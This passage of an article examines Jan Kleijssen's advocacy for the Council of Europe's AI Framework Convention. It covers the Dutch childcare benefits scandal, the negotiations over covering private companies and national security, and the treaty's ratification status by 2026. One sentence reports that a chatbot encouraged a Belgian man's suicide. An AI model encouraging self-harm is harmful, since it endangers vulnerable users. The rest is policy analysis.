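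### His case for binding rules

Kleijssen's main objection to ethical charters was that a citizen "cannot go to court and invoke an ethical standard", though he told Tech for Good that charters were useful for identifying what the law should cover. Two consultants, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, reviewed 116 sets of AI ethics guidelines for the CAHAI committee and found a further weakness. The guidelines agreed on general principles but differed sharply on how to apply them. Transparency was the most common principle, yet it was unclear whether developers should publish their code, open their training data to auditors or do something else.

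The argument for voluntary rules is that companies can adopt a code at once and revise it when the technology changes, whereas a treaty may take years to enter into force. CAHAI accepted this advantage and wanted voluntary standards to supplement the law. It rejected them as a substitute because a system often harms people other than the companies that profit from it. Kleijssen's argument about the courts could also apply to the treaty itself. If governments chose a framework convention, a citizen might be unable to invoke it in court either until national legislation was in place.

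Kleijssen told Justice Trends that the European Convention on Human Rights already applied to machines but covered only part of the problem. The alternative to a new treaty was to let the European Court of Human Rights extend existing rights case by case. As of December 2020, the Court had not yet decided a case specifically about AI, so governments and companies could have waited a long time to learn what the law required.

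Kleijssen also wanted rules for every stage from design to use, because a system can acquire a bias before anyone deploys it. He cited a recruitment tool that Amazon had abandoned. He said it had learned from a company with no women in senior posts and rejected every woman who applied for one. In 2018 Reuters had described a less absolute bias, reporting that the experimental tool learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked down those containing the word "women's". Both accounts support his point, because a rule covering only the tool's use would have come too late to prevent the bias.

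In 2022 he applied the same reasoning to the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting. He told Tech for Good he had proposed that the Council of Europe examine it before millions of people used it, because he expected organised crime, child abuse and violence against women to appear there quickly. Rules are easier to build into a technology early, but legislators then have to guess which technologies will matter. ChatGPT, released that November, gained the kind of mass audience that the metaverse's promoters had predicted but did not get.

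Kleijssen argued that a European organisation should write the rules because it had set global standards before. Two of his examples, the data protection and cybercrime conventions, have many parties outside Europe. His third, the protocol banning human cloning, is weaker. Governments negotiated it quickly after the birth of Dolly the sheep, but the United Kingdom, where scientists had cloned her, never signed it. AI also involves larger commercial interests than any of these subjects did when governments first regulated them.

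Those interests divided governments internally. Kleijssen said that justice ministries tended to favour common rules, while a number of economics ministries feared that rules would make it harder for Europe to compete with the United States and China. Many countries had no settled position. CAHAI's survey suggests that the debate was at an early stage, since 30 member states had an AI strategy or policy but only four had adopted laws on specific AI systems.

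Tech for Good answered the economics ministries by pointing to Europe's medical and financial industries, which had flourished under strict regulation, and to the rapid development of a COVID-19 vaccine. These examples show that regulation and innovation can coexist, but they do not show how much innovation regulation prevents. The vaccine is also an unusual case, because regulators changed their procedures to review the data faster and governments paid for doses in advance. CAHAI argued more carefully that clear rules could encourage investment because developers would know what the law required, provided that the rules were not too detailed.

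Governments could also have left the matter to the European Union, whose AI Act would apply directly in its member states and have regulators to enforce it. For people in those countries, a treaty of general principles might add little. In his Leiden lecture, Kleijssen called the Act a product safety regulation for the single market and argued that the treaty would reach further. The United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Ukraine, the United States, Canada and Japan were negotiating it. This is a good argument for a treaty as well as the Act, although the argument's strength depends on those states ratifying the treaty.

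### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Kleijssen's main example came from his own country. In his account to Tech for Good, the Dutch tax authority used a biased AI system to look for fraud among parents receiving benefits. The system flagged more than 20,000 families, and as many as 10,000 had to repay tens of thousands of euros at short notice. Kleijssen described a single mother of three with €1,000 a month who had to find €100,000 within six months. He said the authorities had taken more than 1,000 children into care. He blamed the lack of AI governance, saying that nobody had tested the system, recognised its biases or supervised it.

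The Dutch tax authority began using its risk model in 2013. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned on 15 January 2021. The magazine wrongly dated these events to February 2021.

Kleijssen's figures also changed. In his Leiden lecture he spoke of up to 35,000 people accused of fraud, 94% of them wrongly, and of some 3,000 children taken from their parents. Part of the increase may reflect later counts, since the government kept recognising new victims for years, but he gave no source. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care between 2015 and 2020, and its later totals were higher. But in 2022 it found no evidence that the scandal itself had made such measures more likely.

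Automated risk scoring did play a part. The tax authority used a model to score applications for benefits, and in July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used applicants' nationality as an indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Contrary to what Kleijssen said, there was some human oversight, because officials checked the applications with the highest scores. But Amnesty International later reported that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

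Much of the harm had other causes. Fraud investigators stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. Officials also read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit over a small error or a missing receipt. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. Tech for Good therefore misses the main reason when it says judges rejected parents' cases because they assumed an automated system could not be wrong.

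Binding data protection law and the ban on discrimination both applied to the parents' case, although Kleijssen said they had "nothing to rely on". The parents, however, had no practical way to find out that a model had selected them, or why. CAHAI's proposed rights to information and human review would have helped with that, but would not have changed the repayment rule.

At the Dutch parliament's request, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional lawyers, gave its opinion on the affair in October 2021. Kleijssen stressed its observation that algorithms had made discriminatory practices systematic. But the opinion was mainly about serious failings in parliament, the administration and the courts, though the Commission thought the country's safeguards had worked in the end. ALLAI wrote that Kleijssen was "involved" in this work but did not say how. His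 Directorate had written a report with the Commission on digital technologies and elections in 2019, so some contact is plausible, but the Commission's independent members adopt its opinions.

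## Retirement, advisory work and the fate of the treaty, 2023–2026

Kleijssen retired from the Council of Europe in February 2023 and became an independent consultant, according to his Swiss Cyber Storm biography. On 16 February ALLAI announced that he had joined its advisory board. In the press release he said that AI offered "unprecedented opportunities for progress" but carried huge risks, and that regulation was urgently needed. By June, he told an audience at Leiden, he and Catelijne Muller were representing ALLAI in the treaty negotiations, which were run by a committee his own staff had served only months earlier.

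### An observer in the negotiations

To attend CAI's meetings, an organisation needed observer status, which required a review and the agreement of every member state. Observers could speak in plenary sessions and comment on drafts in writing, but only the 46 member states could vote. Governments wrote the text in a separate drafting group that excluded companies and campaigners, and they kept its papers confidential. Officials told Hoxtell that this was faster and let delegations speak more frankly, because their positions had been leaking.

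Observers had little time to study CAI's drafts, and secrecy made it hard for them to consult their members. They often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary so that delegates would take note. Hoxtell nevertheless credits civil society groups with the treaty's requirement that states assess AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This may overstate their influence, because CAHAI had already proposed such assessments in 2021. The groups also obtained some wording on environmental impact in the explanatory report. Because the drafting was confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether Kleijssen influenced any of the text as an observer.

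### An award and public talks

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington organisation that trains people in AI policy and campaigns for regulation, gave Kleijssen its government award for 2023. At the same event, it honoured the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the author Beena Ammanath and Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League. The awards recognise outstanding contributions to AI policies that advance fundamental rights, democratic values and the rule of law, according to CAIDP's *Global AI Policy Leaders*. CAIDP also campaigned for the treaty, so the award is better evidence of Kleijssen's standing among the treaty's supporters than of what he achieved.

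RegHorizon calls him "a much-appreciated guest lecturer at leading Universities" but doesn't name the universities. The Leiden lecture is the best documented. He has also spoken at Swiss Cyber Storm, a security conference. The abstract of his talk there, *AI and Human Rights*, describes the Council of Europe's record of setting standards for new technologies.

Kleijssen does not appear to have published an opinion on the final text of the AI Convention. His known views on generative AI and the risks of more advanced systems come from the Leiden lecture, which he gave eleven months before the treaty was adopted.

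### Generative AI and the open letters

Before the lecture, Kleijssen had asked ChatGPT about his host, Hans Franken. It listed Franken's achievements and added that he had died in 2011, though Franken was present at the lecture. Kleijssen preferred to call this a "computer glitch" because "hallucination" attributes a human psychological condition to a machine. He suggested that AI companies had reasons for preferring "hallucination".

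He worried more about gradual change than about sudden catastrophe. Citing the historian Yuval Noah Harari, he asked what would happen to a society if machines alone produced its laws, political narratives and art. He also listed harms that had already occurred, including vaccine disinformation and the suicide of a Belgian man, which a chatbot had encouraged.

One of his technical predictions has proved less accurate. He expected developers to run out of fresh human data by 2026 and to train models on the output of other models, which would make the new models degenerate. Developers have since made heavy use of machine-generated data, but they filter or check it first, and their models have kept improving.

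In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kleijssen said people should not lose sleep over such warnings, "at least not yet". He called both disingenuous and thought they were meant to publicise the leading companies' products. He said a pause would be hard to verify and would probably entrench those companies' lead over smaller ones. He wanted the leading companies to deal with the harms their systems were already causing.

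Kleijssen treated the letters as a single appeal, but they had different signatories and demands. Elon Musk signed the first, which asked for a pause, and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the second, which did not. Commercial motives also do not explain why many academics signed, including Russell, who received an award alongside Kleijssen. The proposed pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so smaller companies could have used it to catch up. Kleijssen's doubts about verification were better founded. He left himself room to change his mind by saying "not yet", but he does not seem to have returned to the question in public.

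### The dispute over private companies

At Leiden, Kleijssen said it was essential for governments to uphold the treaty's minimum safeguards for all uses of AI. Exempting companies, he argued, would be like imposing safety rules on state nuclear plants but not on private ones. The zero drafts had met this standard by applying to both public and private actors. Stoyanova compared the published versions in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that CAI had dropped that wording from the draft it published in July 2023. CAI also dropped explicit individual rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know when one is dealing with an AI system.

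The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies, so American negotiators had little domestic law to support a wider commitment. They proposed letting each state choose whether to extend the treaty to other companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported them.

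The European Commission wanted the opposite default, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. A government could have left its companies out under either proposal, but the Commission's would have required it to do so openly.

The talks reached a stalemate in January 2024. The United States and its allies, by then including Israel, threatened not to sign a treaty that covered companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The Commission objected that companies' use of AI also threatened human rights, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. CAIDP's president, Merve Hickok, and the former American diplomat John Shattuck took the same side in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that the problems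 were clearest in the private sector and giving healthcare, hiring and credit as examples.

The Commission was in a weak position to hold out. According to Hoxtell, Germany, France, Spain and several other EU governments cared more about attracting signatories than about an ambitious text. The AI Act would bind companies operating in the EU whatever the treaty contained. The companies put up little resistance because they realised early that the treaty would place no direct obligations on them. Far fewer of their representatives attended the plenaries after July 2023.

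Governments settled the dispute in Article 3. Every party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies' AI, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each government has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

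Hoxtell regards this as a victory for the American approach. That is broadly right, although a party may not simply ignore its companies. It is unclear what a party must do, because neither the treaty nor its explanatory report defines "other appropriate measures". Babická and Giacomin pointed this out in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, written for the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation. A government could therefore argue that fairly modest steps were enough.

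Only three signatories have declared how they will address companies under the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the treaty's rules to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but didn't specify them. The other 18 can wait until they ratify.

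Under the compromise, the treaty would cover the Dutch tax authority's risk model, one of Kleijssen's examples, because a public authority used it. The treaty's detailed rules would apply to Amazon's recruitment tool, another of his examples, only if the United States ratified the treaty and chose to apply those rules to companies.

### National security, defence and research

The Americans wanted the treaty to cover national security more widely than the Europeans did. They reasoned that governments such as China's could then not join without accepting limits on their security services. But EU member states insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the United States eventually gave way.

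Parties therefore do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. A security service that used AI to select people for surveillance could skip the treaty's impact assessment. Babická and Giacomin objected that the European Court of Human Rights usually asks whether a particular restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate, whereas the treaty exempts a whole class of activities in advance. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies to exempt activities, so people in member states can challenge a security service's conduct before the Court, but without the additional safeguards that the AI treaty would have given them.

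The treaty does not cover national defence. According to the Council of Europe, it also exempts research and development, except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Kleijssen had wanted rules to apply from the design stage onwards, but under this exemption a developer could build a bias into a system before most of the treaty's obligations applied.

### Criticism and the case for flexibility

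The Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the draft but called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". In a unanimous opinion, it urged all member states to apply the treaty to companies in full when they ratified. It also wanted a provision on health and the environment, firmer language on banning certain uses of AI, and an exemption for national security and defence activities only if they complied with human rights law. The governments adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, still leaving each state to choose whether to apply it in full to companies.

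That March, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had warned that the draft was so general that states would apply it differently. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch thought that leaving out companies would send "a dangerous signal" and that governments could use national security to cover abuses. In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, the researcher Mahmoud Javadi described the choice on companies as a "get-out clause".

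European negotiators replied that the treaty had to be flexible for countries outside Europe to sign it. CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, said that the rules had to be binding but leave governments room to fit them to their own legal systems. Stoyanova found that the negotiators had lowered the level of protection, but argued that general obligations are not necessarily weak. The treaty has none of the risk classes that CAHAI had proposed, yet its principles could help courts decide what existing human rights require when a government uses AI.

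So far the concessions have secured signatures but no ratifications from outside Europe. Five of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that took part in the negotiations have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has since rescinded the executive order that shaped the American position.

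### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026).

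In late October 2026 the EU was still the only party. The treaty needs four more ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 states and none of them has signed separately, so the three will probably come from the 15 non-EU member states that have signed. Switzerland is one candidate. Participants at a conference in Zurich in September discussed how it might ratify, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

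This is not unusually slow. The data protection convention took more than four years to enter into force after it opened for signature, and the Cybercrime Convention took more than two and a half. But the Conference of the Parties, the body of government representatives who will review how states apply the AI Convention, cannot begin work until the convention enters into force.

### His forecasts and aims compared with the result

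In a 2021 interview with Justice Trends, Kleijssen said he hoped for a treaty within two and a half years, by about the end of 2023. The Institute for Accountability in the Digital Age, introducing a talk by him in June 2022, also expected it in 2023. Governments adopted it less than five months after that, the Commission having held up the talks for much of 2022. Kleijssen also told Tech for Good that governments had allowed less than two years for the negotiations. They met that limit if the period is counted from CAI's first plenary in April 2022 to its agreement on the text in March 2024. His forecasts were close for adoption, but the treaty is still not in force.

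He was also largely right about what the treaty would contain. It provides in some form for the impact assessments, national supervision and supervised testing he had expected at Leiden. It falls short of his aim of equal safeguards for public and private uses of AI, because each government decides how far to apply the rules to companies.

It is harder to judge whether the treaty has achieved the global reach he wanted. Its signatories include states in North America, South America, Asia and the Middle East, a wide range for a treaty drafted by a European organisation. But six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate it, including Australia, Mexico and Argentina, have not signed. China, one of the two leading developers of AI, took no part in the negotiations.
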